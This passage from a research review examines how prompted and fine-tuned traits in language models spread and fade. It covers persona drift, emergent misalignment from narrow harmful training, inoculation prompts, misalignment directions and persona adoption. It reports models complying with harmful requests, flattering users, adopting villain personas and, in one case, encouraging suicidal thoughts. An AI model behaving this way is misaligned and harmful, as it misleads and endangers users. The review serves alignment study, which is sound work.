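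In a similar control for demonstrations of a trait, a second model could read the eight exchanges and predict how the first will behave. If it does as well as the first model, the self-description is evidence only of reading comprehension. Another control could test whether a model is describing its own behavior or the text in its prompt. Gemini rarely gave reckless advice when such advice appeared in its prompt as documents rather than as examples to continue. If it called itself reckless then, it would be describing the text rather than its own behavior. Nobody appears to have published either control for a trait taught by demonstration, or compared self-descriptions after prompting with those after training on the same examples.

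A fine-tuned model has no examples in its prompt to read, so the usual control is to train a second model on the same information about the first. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, which gave no sign of privileged access. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which models predicted themselves better than an equally informed second model did. In both studies, the researchers trained the models to predict their own behavior. Behavioral self-awareness is more surprising because the training teaches only the behavior.

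Without such training, a model's account of itself may be mostly a general account of AI assistants. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with the models' measured behavior in different situations. The average correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation. It rose to 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions, but was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points when they had only a description.

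These results don't necessarily conflict with GPT-4.1's self-ratings. Blandfort and Pawar asked which situations bring out a behavior in an ordinary model, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues compared a model before and after a drastic change. A model's self-ratings may reflect a large change in its character even if it can't predict when a particular habit will show.

### Role-play that the model recognizes

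A prompted model may also describe itself as a character while recognizing that it is playing one. When a reader repeated the Hitler experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 facts in the prompt, some answers included comments that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing, and that personas learned from examples in a prompt are largely role-play. They added that early experiments suggested this was less true of fine-tuned personas.

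Later work by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, *Personascope*, partly supports this. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, using 32 examples in its prompt, a two-sentence system prompt or fine-tuning. Each version introduced itself as Voldemort. When asked to step out of any character and say who they really were, models that had picked up a persona from examples in the prompt usually dropped it completely. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused, while the fine-tuned and system-prompt versions gave advice.

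Fine-tuning also produced the only persona that the researchers classed as justifying itself from within the story. When asked how it knew Python, the fine-tuned Voldemort insisted that it must have mastered the language on its travels. But the system prompt made the model keep the identity at least as firmly as ordinary fine-tuning did, so the clearest divide was between examples and the other two methods rather than between prompting and training. The truth probes that Sturgeon and colleagues used also showed little difference between system prompts and ordinary persona fine-tuning.

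This result may not hold for every model. A system prompt had much less effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.35 for depth of adoption, than on Llama, which scored 0.96. A reader also noted that the result seems to conflict with the finding by Maiya and colleagues that hostile prompts break trained characters less easily than characters set by a prompt. That study used smaller models, which may follow system prompts less well.

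The wording of the question also affects whether a model seems to recognize its role. When Berczi and colleagues replaced a leading question with an open one, the share of answers acknowledging the role fell from 95 to 45 percent for personas tied to a marker in the prompt. A developer who asks "You're only playing a character, aren't you?" may get agreement from a model that would not otherwise have mentioned it.

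### Side effects and forecasts

Self-reports would be most useful as a warning if they revealed unintended changes. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that people had fine-tuned, often for purposes unrelated to safety, and shared online. They measured how readily each version complied with harmful requests, then asked it whether it had become safer, riskier or neither on subjects such as weapons and fraud.

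On a held-out set of these models, the Qwen versions were right 12.9 percent of the time and the Gemma versions 29.4 percent, while random guessing would give 33.3 percent. The question is harder than asking a model whether its code is secure, because the answer depends on how the original model behaved. Some of the information seems to be present in the activations, since training an extra adapter to report such changes raised accuracy on the same models to 72.6 percent for Qwen and 60.6 percent for Gemma. These scores were only modestly better than always giving the most common answer, which would have scored 64.6 and 53.7 percent.

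Before training, Hunter and colleagues asked their three models to predict whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not affect another. Some prompts named the traits, and others showed five training examples for each. The models predicted the direction correctly 60 percent of the time. The rank correlation between their forecasts and the measured spillover was 0.23 for Qwen3.5-9B and about the same for the other two, so the forecasts accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the ranks.

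A model's forecast of no spillover is therefore weak reassurance, and a trial with a system prompt remains the better warning.

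## How long a prompted trait lasts in a conversation

A trait set by a system prompt usually weakens as a conversation goes on, even if the prompt stays in place. Researchers call this persona drift. In the longest tests, models playing fictional characters had begun to slip out of character by the seventh round of everyday requests, but they stayed in character through most of a hundred-question interview about the character. Few experiments compare a prompted trait with a fine-tuned one over the same long conversation. In the one that comes closest, fine-tuning had a slight advantage.

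### Reach and duration

Fading and spreading are different quantities. Let $r(d,t)$ be the share of answers that show a trait when the user asks about subject $d$ in round $t$, where a round is one user message and one reply. Suppose the eight flattering replies about business plans stay in the prompt. Comparing business with code review in the first round measures spread. Comparing code review in round 1 with code review in round 50 measures fading. A user who starts with a business plan and gets to code fifty rounds later sees both effects at once:

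$$r(\text{business},1)-r(\text{code},50)=\big[r(\text{business},1)-r(\text{code},1)\big]+\big[r(\text{code},1)-r(\text{code},50)\big].$$

Suppose the three rates are 90, 80 and 30 percent. Flattery has dropped by 60 points, but only 10 of those come from the change of subject. The other 50 come from the trait fading later in the conversation, after it had spread almost fully to code.

How long a trait lasts also depends on what happens to the prompt. The prompt may stay in place while the user changes the subject or the conversation grows long. New demonstrations may stop while the earlier ones remain in the context, or someone may clear the context.

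### When the subject changes

A prompted persona can carry over to a new subject for at least one more turn. In an experiment from *The Assistant Axis*, models played one of 275 roles while answering an unrelated question, and then received a harmful request. The researchers measured how far the first reply was from the default persona, along a direction in the activations that separates the ordinary assistant from other characters. The further away it was, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default but the demon gave more harmful answers.

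The same researchers ran conversations of up to 15 turns without any system prompt, 100 on each of four subjects. Three models stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

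The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position along this direction, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's character therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written. Gradual build-up may still play a part, since each message also depended on the conversation so far.

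This drift can move a model with no assigned persona away from its default, whereas a prompted persona usually fades back toward it. An emotional conversation might therefore sustain some prompted characters that a series of coding requests would weaken, but this experiment didn't test that.

### When the conversation grows long

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations, an interviewer asked about the character's childhood, values and favorite books. In others, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. A judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 on the character's knowledge, style and consistency.

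With ordinary requests, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the last rounds. The ordinary requests changed the subject almost every time, so this difference combines the effects of new subjects and of a longer conversation. The system prompt did affect responses to ordinary requests at first, because otherwise the ratings would have had little room to fall.

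Some parts of the persona faded even when the conversation stayed on the subject of the character. The researchers also stopped the conversations at ten points and asked separate test questions. Answers to questions about the character's life and expertise got worse after both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them. The characters' scores on a personality test moved toward those of the same model without a persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the model with a persona from the model without one had fallen by 41 percent. Larger models also lost some of the persona, but less than smaller ones did.

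Side effects of the personas faded too. At first, the characters complied with harmful requests more often than the ordinary assistant did, but this difference shrank as the conversations went on. The interviews also made the models refuse more harmless requests, which a developer would not have predicted from the persona wearing off alone. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, initially answered a question about staging a massacre for a TV show but refused after 102 rounds.

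### Fewer chances to show the trait

A trait can also appear to fade because the conversation moves to subjects that give the trait less chance to show. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each speaker. Four judge models rated the visible symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders of the persona, the student's average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

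The size of this decline may depend on what the friend asks. In a related experiment by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), reported in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, judges rated what students with strong symptoms said. Their ratings fell by 4.0 points on a 36-point scale over nine rounds of free conversation, but by only 0.1 when fixed questions kept returning to lectures, group work and homework. The models also filled in a symptom questionnaire about themselves, and these self-ratings changed by only 0.1 points during the free conversation.

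The models could still describe the persona and still showed it when a question called for it, so the researchers warn that a lower score doesn't mean a model has lost the persona. Fixed questions have their own drawback, since they may bring out the behavior the judges are looking for.

The decline also varies by model. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with 18-turn conversations, in which the average drop for strong symptoms was 3.5 points. The drop was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

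Related conversation also seems to help with other kinds of prompted information. *MMPB* (2025) tests whether models that process images keep using what they have read about a person's appearance and preferences. General conversation lowered the models' scores more than conversation about those details did.

Conversations should offer more chances for flattery than for ADHD symptoms, because users often share work or opinions. A drop in flattery when a user asks for feedback in round 50 would be better evidence that the trait has faded than a drop in ADHD symptoms during small talk.

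### Why a prompted trait fades

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. For example, one copy might be told to speak French and the other to express joy. In each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a program to score the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own prompt and started following the other copy's. One proposed cause is that the model gives less attention to the start of a long context.

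When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads gives a weight $\alpha_i$ to every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to a system prompt of $n$ tokens is

$$\pi=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i.$$

If an attention head spread its attention evenly, a 200-token prompt followed by 100 rounds of 300 tokens each would receive less than 1 percent of it. In a head from the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's actual share fell in steps, staying roughly level within each reply and dropping sharply between turns.

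The researchers then increased the prompt's share of attention by replacing $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scaling down the other weights to match. With $k=0.5$, a share of 10 percent becomes about 32 percent. The change helped the model follow its prompt for longer but lowered its score on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation had similar benefits and drawbacks. These results show that more attention to the prompt can reduce drift, but not that weakening attention normally causes it.

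Conversation length alone can't explain why personas fade. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations with the same number of tokens, ordinary requests still weakened personas more than interviews did. All of their conversations also fitted easily within the models' context windows.

Another possible cause is the model's own replies, which join the context and act as new demonstrations. They can sustain a trait or speed up its decline. If the model keeps flattering the user for 50 rounds after the original eight exchanges, the context will contain 58 flattering examples, whereas 50 plain answers would outnumber the original eight. This may be why characters lasted longer in interviews, where each reply gave the model another example of the character.

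Trained personas provide more direct evidence. Maiya and colleagues had the original assistant write the first reply in a conversation, then asked a model with a trained persona to "Tell me more". Models given only the first stage of character training returned to the ordinary assistant's manner more often than models given both stages. A single reply in that manner can therefore weaken even a trained trait, although more thorough training makes this less likely.

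A pull toward the default persona would explain why the characters studied by Luz de Araujo and colleagues became more like the ordinary assistant, not more erratic. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a similar idea, that when two models talk without a human, they settle into the character that training reinforced most. But this pull doesn't explain why some conversations weaken a persona faster than others, so it probably works together with the other causes.

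Reminders slow the decline but don't stop it. The table shows the main results from Leins and colleagues, who compared rates of decline from the second of seven measurements onward, when reminders could first have an effect.

| Message added during the conversation | First score (0–54) | Last score (0–54) | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
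| Full persona description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instructions about specific behaviors, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Each message stayed in the context for only one reply. With the first two kinds of message, scores barely changed across intervals that included a message but fell by about 5 points across intervals that didn't. The specific instructions had an advantage in this test because the model that wrote them had information on which symptoms had become less visible, measured on the scale used for the final score. The instructions could therefore target exactly what the judges were counting.

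### When the demonstrations stop

In most experiments with demonstrations, including those with the Hitler facts, the test question comes immediately after the examples. These experiments don't show what happens if the examples stay at the top of the context while the user talks about other things for an hour.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), which compared models' behavior in two kinds of conversation. In one, users' messages became more personal over seven turns and then returned to small talk for four. In the other, the conversation stayed shallow throughout. Of 38 differences in behavior at turn 7, 30 were still detectable at turn 11. The estimated share of the effect that remained ranged from 38 percent in Phi-4 to 78 percent in Qwen3-32B.

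An influence can therefore continue after its source stops, though four turns is a short test. The researchers can't tell whether the personal messages themselves or the recent conversation more generally caused the lasting effect. The model's own replies to those messages also remained in the context.

### When the context is cleared

Clearing the context removes a prompted trait but not a fine-tuned one. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked seven models to describe a working day in a fresh conversation. Judges scored the descriptions for ADHD symptoms, and the average was 20.0 out of 36 when the prompt described a strong case of ADHD and 2.2 when it contained no persona.

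In a product, clearing the context often restores a prompted trait to full strength, because the software adds the system prompt again at the start of every conversation. Users who have many short conversations may therefore never see the trait fade. Clearing the context also removes any demonstrations the user typed in, unless the product saved a note about them in its memory.

### A trained trait in the same conversation

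In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) come closest to following both prompted and trained traits over time. They fine-tuned three large models to speak like real participants in court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions. For comparison, they gave the original models system prompts describing the same people and giving examples of their speech. The models then simulated whole meetings, and a classifier guessed which participant had produced each line. The table shows how the classifier's accuracy changed between the first and last tenth of a meeting. In some versions, the text also included labels for what each speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion.

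| Change in accuracy (points) | Prompt only | Fine-tuned | Prompt only, with labels | Fine-tuned, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −18 | −5 | −14 | +3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −4 | −9 | +1 | −3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −10 | +10 | −12 | +8 |

Fine-tuned personas held up better in two of the three models. The results are averages over only three kinds of meeting, and some of the margins of error are as large as the changes. The fine-tuned models also had the system prompts, so the experiment shows what training adds to a prompt. The models received only the latest 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so a steadily growing context can't explain why the prompted GPT-OSS and Qwen personas became less recognizable.

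Training can also help a model keep a persona that comes from a prompt. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for replies that agreed with their assigned persona. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55 percent and worked better than supervised fine-tuning. But the models learned to stick to whatever persona they received, so the result doesn't show how long a trait lasts when the trait itself comes from training.

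A better test would use two copies of one model, one with flattering demonstrations in its prompt and one fine-tuned on flattering replies. Researchers would first adjust the number of demonstrations and the amount of training until both copies flattered business owners equally often. Both would then receive the same fifty user messages. In one version of the test, the messages would all be about business, and in another they would move between code, health and politics. After every ten messages, researchers would copy the conversation and ask for feedback on a business plan and a piece of code in the copy, so that these requests didn't influence later replies. *SPASM* (2026) uses separate copies of a conversation to measure prompted personas. An unmodified model would also receive the same messages, in case the conversation itself encourages flattery.

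The researchers could then repeat the experiment with the same plain, honest replies inserted into both histories. If only the prompted flattery disappeared, the result would show that training protects a trait against contrary examples. If the prompted and trained flattery faded equally, the replies already in the conversation would matter more than how the model had learned to flatter.

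## Explanations of why narrow training can spread further than narrow demonstrations

Old bird names changed a model's whole manner after fine-tuning but did almost nothing in a prompt. Domingues and colleagues describe the reason why narrow training spreads so broadly as still contested. This section compares five explanations:

- **Attribution:** a model can treat examples in a prompt as part of one request, but a change to the weights carries no such label.
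- **Economy:** training finds a broad change more easily than a narrow one.
- **Similar inputs:** unrelated questions share features with the training questions.
- **Dose:** training usually involves more teaching.
- **Bayesian updating:** examples shift the odds that a model adopts a persona, whichever way it receives them.

Most of the evidence is about why traits spread after training. Much less of it shows why a trait would spread less when the same examples are given in a prompt.

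### Attribution

Eight flattering exchanges in a model's prompt can have several explanations specific to that conversation. For example, the user may want compliments or may be collecting samples of bad advice. After fine-tuning, the examples are no longer in the prompt, so when a user asks a later question, nothing there indicates that the flattery applied only to a particular request.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict how training on an answer will change the assistant, they ask what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who puts security holes in code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious person. Similarly,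 someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century, so training on those names makes the assistant more like a person from that time.

Labels change how far a trait spreads, as we would expect if attribution matters. Gemini stopped giving reckless answers when its prompt labeled the reckless exchanges as bad examples. Models that had picked up a persona from examples usually dropped it when asked to step out of character. In training, using an inoculation prompt, which asks for the unwanted trait, makes that trait less common later. Marks and colleagues explain that when a user has requested insecure code, writing it is a sign of obedience rather than malice.

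But Gemini also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after eight unlabeled examples, so models don't always confine demonstrations to one task. A fine-tuned model could learn a narrow rule, such as using the old name whenever someone asks about a bird. Attribution explains why the data allow the broader change, but not why training produces it rather than the narrow rule.

### Inoculation as a test

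Inoculation also has a simpler explanation, which involves no judgment about anyone's intentions: a prompt that asks for a trait leaves training less to change. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If the token in the training example has score $z$ and probability $p$, the loss changes with the score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1.$$

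Suppose a model gives a flattering word a probability of 0.1. Training on that word pushes its score up with a strength of 0.9. If an instruction to flatter the user has already raised the probability to 0.9, training pushes with a strength of only 0.1.

This fits the earlier finding that prompts which bring out a trait more strongly before training usually suppress it better afterward. It also explains why an inoculation prompt can work without excusing the behavior. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment even though it gives no innocent reason for insecure code.

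Inoculation doesn't fully prevent a model from learning the trait, however. Tan and colleagues found it relatively easy to bring misalignment back in inoculated models with a system prompt such as "You are evil", and even "You write insecure code" brought some of it back. Irrelevant training prompts, such as the one about honey, can also partly suppress a trait, although they neither request it nor make it more likely. Some of inoculation's effect must therefore come from tying the trait to the wording of the prompt.

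A researcher could separate these explanations by using two training prompts that make flattery equally likely but imply different motives, such as a user who wants cheering up and an assistant who wants to manipulate people. If attribution is right, the flattery should have different side effects under the two prompts, while the argument from the loss implies little difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides a hint in favor of attribution. The first training step was already linked to broad misalignment, and the strength of the link depended on the intent implied by the data. But in the same paper's full training runs, an educational reason for the insecure code didn't make the model any safer.

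### Economy

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data either by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or by becoming generally harmful. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares these two solutions. The model learned the narrow one only when the researchers added a penalty based on KL divergence, the measure Zhao and colleagues used to protect the default persona.

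They found a direction inside the model for each solution and compared the two. The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it reached a lower loss on the narrow training data. It was also more stable, meaning that it held up better when slightly disturbed. Training is noisy, so it is less likely to settle on a solution that small disturbances spoil. The general direction also had more influence on the model's behavior on pre-training text, which suggests that it was already important in the model before any harmful training.

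A toy calculation shows why a broad solution can be cheaper. Suppose a model represents each question with two numbers, one for how strongly it asks for feedback and one for how much it concerns business. A business plan is $x=(3,1)$, a code review is $(3,0)$, and a factual question about business is $(0,1)$. The amount of flattery is $w\cdot x$, where the two weights in $w$ start at zero. Training on business plans should raise the flattery to 1. Gradient descent moves $w$ in the direction of $x$ and stops at

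$$w=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}=(0.3,\,0.1).$$

The model now flatters programmers at a level of 0.9, but only at 0.1 in factual answers about business. The narrower solution $w=(0,1)$ fits the business plans equally well and doesn't change code reviews, but it is more than three times as far from the starting point. If the developer adds one code review with an honest reply, the narrower solution becomes the only one that fits.

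Real networks are far more complicated, but several results agree with this picture. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better general alignment than the other. The largest such advantage in alignment was 14 points out of 100 with 24 test questions but 1.5 points with 320, so most of the 14-point advantage was noise.

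Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a trait spreads because training favors small weight changes. If that were the reason, stronger pressure toward small weights should increase the spread. Mukherjee and colleagues varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, but the slopes for unsafe advice in Qwen2.5-14B differed by at most 0.13. This is only a rough test, because weight decay can pull weights toward zero instead of toward their original values.

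How far a trait spreads also depends on which weights training can change. In OLMo-3-7B, the slope from medical advice to extreme sports was 0.82 when the researchers trained every layer, 1.15 when they trained only the first three layers, and 0.69 when they trained only the last three. The easiest solution for training to find may therefore be broader in some parts of a network than in others.

A narrow solution doesn't always require a large tradeoff either. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares two ways to stop a student model from acquiring malicious behavior from its teacher's data. One is a KL penalty. The other, corridor regularization, penalizes only large movements along a direction for the trait.

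| Training method | Misaligned answers (%) | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.6 | – |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.1 | −3.5 |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.9 | −8.8 |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.6 | −12.3 |
| Corridor regularization | 6.5 | 0 |

Corridor regularization prevented most of the misalignment without reducing the student's accuracy, so the trade-off seen with the KL penalty, between accuracy and avoiding the trait, is not inevitable. Training may settle on a broad solution because it is easy to find, even when a narrow one would work as well. However, corridor regularization requires a developer to know in advance which trait to monitor.

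There may also be more than one general solution. The researchers who compared the broad and narrow solutions report that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction for general misalignment. Li and colleagues found this only for datasets with a similar format. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for the directions from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent.

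An explanation based on economy in weight changes doesn't cover prompts, which change no weights. It can account for a difference between prompting and training only if a model reading demonstrations has no similar preference for the broad interpretation.

### Similar inputs

The toy calculation also shows where a trained trait should appear. For a new question $x'$, the amount of flattery is

$$w\cdot x'=\frac{x\cdot x'}{\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

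so questions that resemble the training questions more closely get more of it. Bakman and colleagues make the same argument about a layer of a network. If the layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, changing the matrix by $\Delta W$ changes the output by $h\,\Delta W$, and similar activations receive similar changes. A breeder's question about which calves to keep and a manager's question about whom to hire could be close together in the model even though people would answer them very differently.

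Researchers should be able to predict where a trait will appear by comparing questions before training. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between distance and evil answers, which supports this prediction. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation on the same questions was only −0.07, so nearby questions didn't simply invite evil answers from any model. In the three advice datasets, though, nearby questions were also more open-ended, which may have given the fine-tuned models more room to misbehave. The insecure-code data showed no strong link of this kind.

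Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations for each question. They used the 128 main directions of the shifts for training questions to reconstruct the shifts for test questions. The reconstructed and actual shifts had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9. In a middle layer, the overlap between a test question's activations and those of the training questions before fine-tuning accounted on average for 84 percent of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3 percent for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training questions accounted for only 26 percent.

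Bakman and colleagues tested the cause by making the training questions less similar to sensitive questions, such as those about equality between people. During training, they subtracted a multiple of the average activation for the sensitive questions from the activations for the training questions. Misaligned answers became much less common in most of their tests. But some of the improvement may have come from the models learning the training data less well, since their average training loss fell from 3.99 to only 1.32, compared with 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning.

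Similarity to the training data doesn't fully explain a trained model's answers. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the evil scores for the same question typically varied by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance from the training data barely predicted these changes. A direction fitted to the model's earlier evil scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

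These studies explain why a trait spreads after training. Training would spread it further than prompting only if a prompted model also distinguished between questions that a fine-tuned model treats alike. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, offer some evidence of this. They taught models to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 under two meaningless labels, "Baz" and "Rud". Each model received the same examples in the same order, either in its prompt or as training data, with up to 200 examples per label.

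Llama-3-8B reached similar accuracy with fine-tuning and with examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning, its activations in the middle layers collapsed into two groups, one for each label. With the examples in the prompt, the activations still reflected differences between individual pairs of numbers. If fine-tuning on flattery similarly weakened the difference between business plans and other requests, the flattery would spread to those requests. But Confavreux and colleagues tested only number pairs, so their study doesn't show what happens to unrelated questions.

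The prompted model also relied more on habits from pre-training, such as checking which of two numbers is larger. This fits the finding that demonstrations bring out famous characters more easily than obscure ones. When the two labels strictly alternated in the examples, the prompted model gave every new pair the same label, regardless of the numbers.

### Dose

The bird names had no effect in prompts with up to 90 examples. Fine-tuning showed the model 208 examples three times each, or 624 in total. If this difference in dose explains why training spreads a trait further, the gap should shrink when prompting and training teach the trait equally strongly.

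Within training, the lines fitted by Mukherjee and colleagues show that more learning brings more spread. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between training loss and alignment on their 320 questions, so models that had learned the harmful data better also tended to be less aligned elsewhere. Hunter and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern across prompting and training, with a correlation of 0.45 between on-target effect and spillover.

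But more demonstrations don't always strengthen the effect. Gemini gave fewer harmful answers with 64 reckless examples than with eight, and some older models showed no consistent effect even with 128. Repetition may also work differently in a prompt, because a second copy of an example adds little information, whereas a second training pass changes the weights again. Putting all 208 bird names in a prompt three times would match the number of examples in training, but it might not teach the model as much.

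### A prior and accumulating evidence

Bigelow and colleagues describe learning from demonstrations as Bayesian inference, in which evidence gradually changes the probability of a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that a particular persona should produce the next answer. Their formula for the log-odds of persona $c$ after $N$ examples is

$$\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

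where $x$ is the prompt. The prior $b$ is the log-odds without any examples, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly further examples lose their force. If every example counted fully, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. The researchers used a power of $N$ because earlier work had found slower growth.

Take a flattering persona with $b=-6$, $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$ (invented values). The log-odds are then $-6+2\sqrt{N}$. They reach zero, where the persona is as likely as not, at

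$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}=3^2=9.$$

The probability is 12 percent with four examples and 88 percent with sixteen. The behavior changes abruptly even though the evidence accumulates smoothly. The table shows what happens if something else raises the prior first.

| Examples in the prompt | Prior of −6 | Prior of −4 | Prior of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
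| 1 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 9 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 16 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

In the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, steering raised the prior. Adding a persona vector with strength $m$ contributed a further term, $am$, to the log-odds, where $a$ is a constant. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's behavior on five personas. The formula also predicted the number of examples needed to reach the halfway point, with a correlation of 0.97. The tests used yes-or-no questions about the persona. They covered a limited range of steering strengths because the effect became irregular at higher strengths.

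Bigelow and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, but the theory from Marks and colleagues implies that training raises the probability of characters who would give the training answers, which would mean a higher $b$ in the formula. If fine-tuning raised $b$ from −6 to −4, a developer would see flattery in only 2 percent of answers when the prompt had no examples, but four flattering exchanges in a user's prompt would then produce as much flattery as nine did before.

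This account predicts that prompting and training will have similar effects. Let $D$ be the eight flattering replies. An ideal Bayesian learner that trained on them once would end up with

$$p_{\theta'}(c)=p_\theta(c\mid D),$$

so the fine-tuned model would adopt the persona exactly as often as the original model with the replies in its prompt. A difference has to come from something else, such as repeated passes that count the same evidence several times.

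The bird names are harder to explain because the narrow rule about birds and the nineteenth-century setting fit the examples equally well. More examples would not change an ideal learner's relative odds between the two. Training must therefore favor the broad explanation for some reason other than fit, and the obvious candidate is its simplicity.

The account also has mixed success with the Hitler persona. GPT-4.1's rates of 71 percent after two training passes and 99 percent after five correspond to log-odds of 0.9 and 4.6, so the formula correctly predicts that counterexamples in the prompt will reverse the heavier training less easily. But after light training, the first few counterexamples strengthened the persona, which the formula can explain only if their format counts as evidence for the Hitler persona.

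Changing the prior on a single persona should also affect every question to the same degree. But the breeding data affected answers about equality far more than other answers, and emergent misalignment weakens as questions become less like the training data. To account for these patterns, the explanation would need many personas, or a prior that depends on the question.

### Facts and dispositions

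In some senses, prompting generalizes better than training. It usually did when Lampinen and colleagues taught models facts. One of their datasets used invented words in logical statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", to test whether the model would conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned models did better than chance, but models given the whole dataset in the prompt did much better.

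Another dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in invented words. Prompting did moderately better than fine-tuning overall, with larger advantages on reversed statements and logical inferences. Neither method did well when the training data mentioned only one fact about a category. Greater exposure to the data can't explain the prompt's advantage, because fine-tuning took hundreds of steps and, for the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents.

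Testing whether a fact has spread requires the model to use it in a new way. Training on "A is B" makes "B" a more probable continuation after "A", but the answer to the reverse question is "A", which the training never rewarded. A model can spread flattery without such an inference by reusing phrases like "You are absolutely right", which suit a code review as well as a business plan.

The celebrity experiment suggests that failure to generalize facts and broad generalization of traits have a common cause. The fine-tuned model preferred names that had been answers in training, and this habit, like a narrowly trained trait, spread too far. Researchers count this as a failure to generalize because the experiment tests facts, but they would count it as broad generalization in a test of traits.

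As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the training data in its prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than prompting with the original data. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model these conclusions if the training data states them. A developer who wants a trait to stay narrow could similarly have a model write examples of cases where the trait doesn't apply and add them to the training set.

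### Similar spillover from both routes

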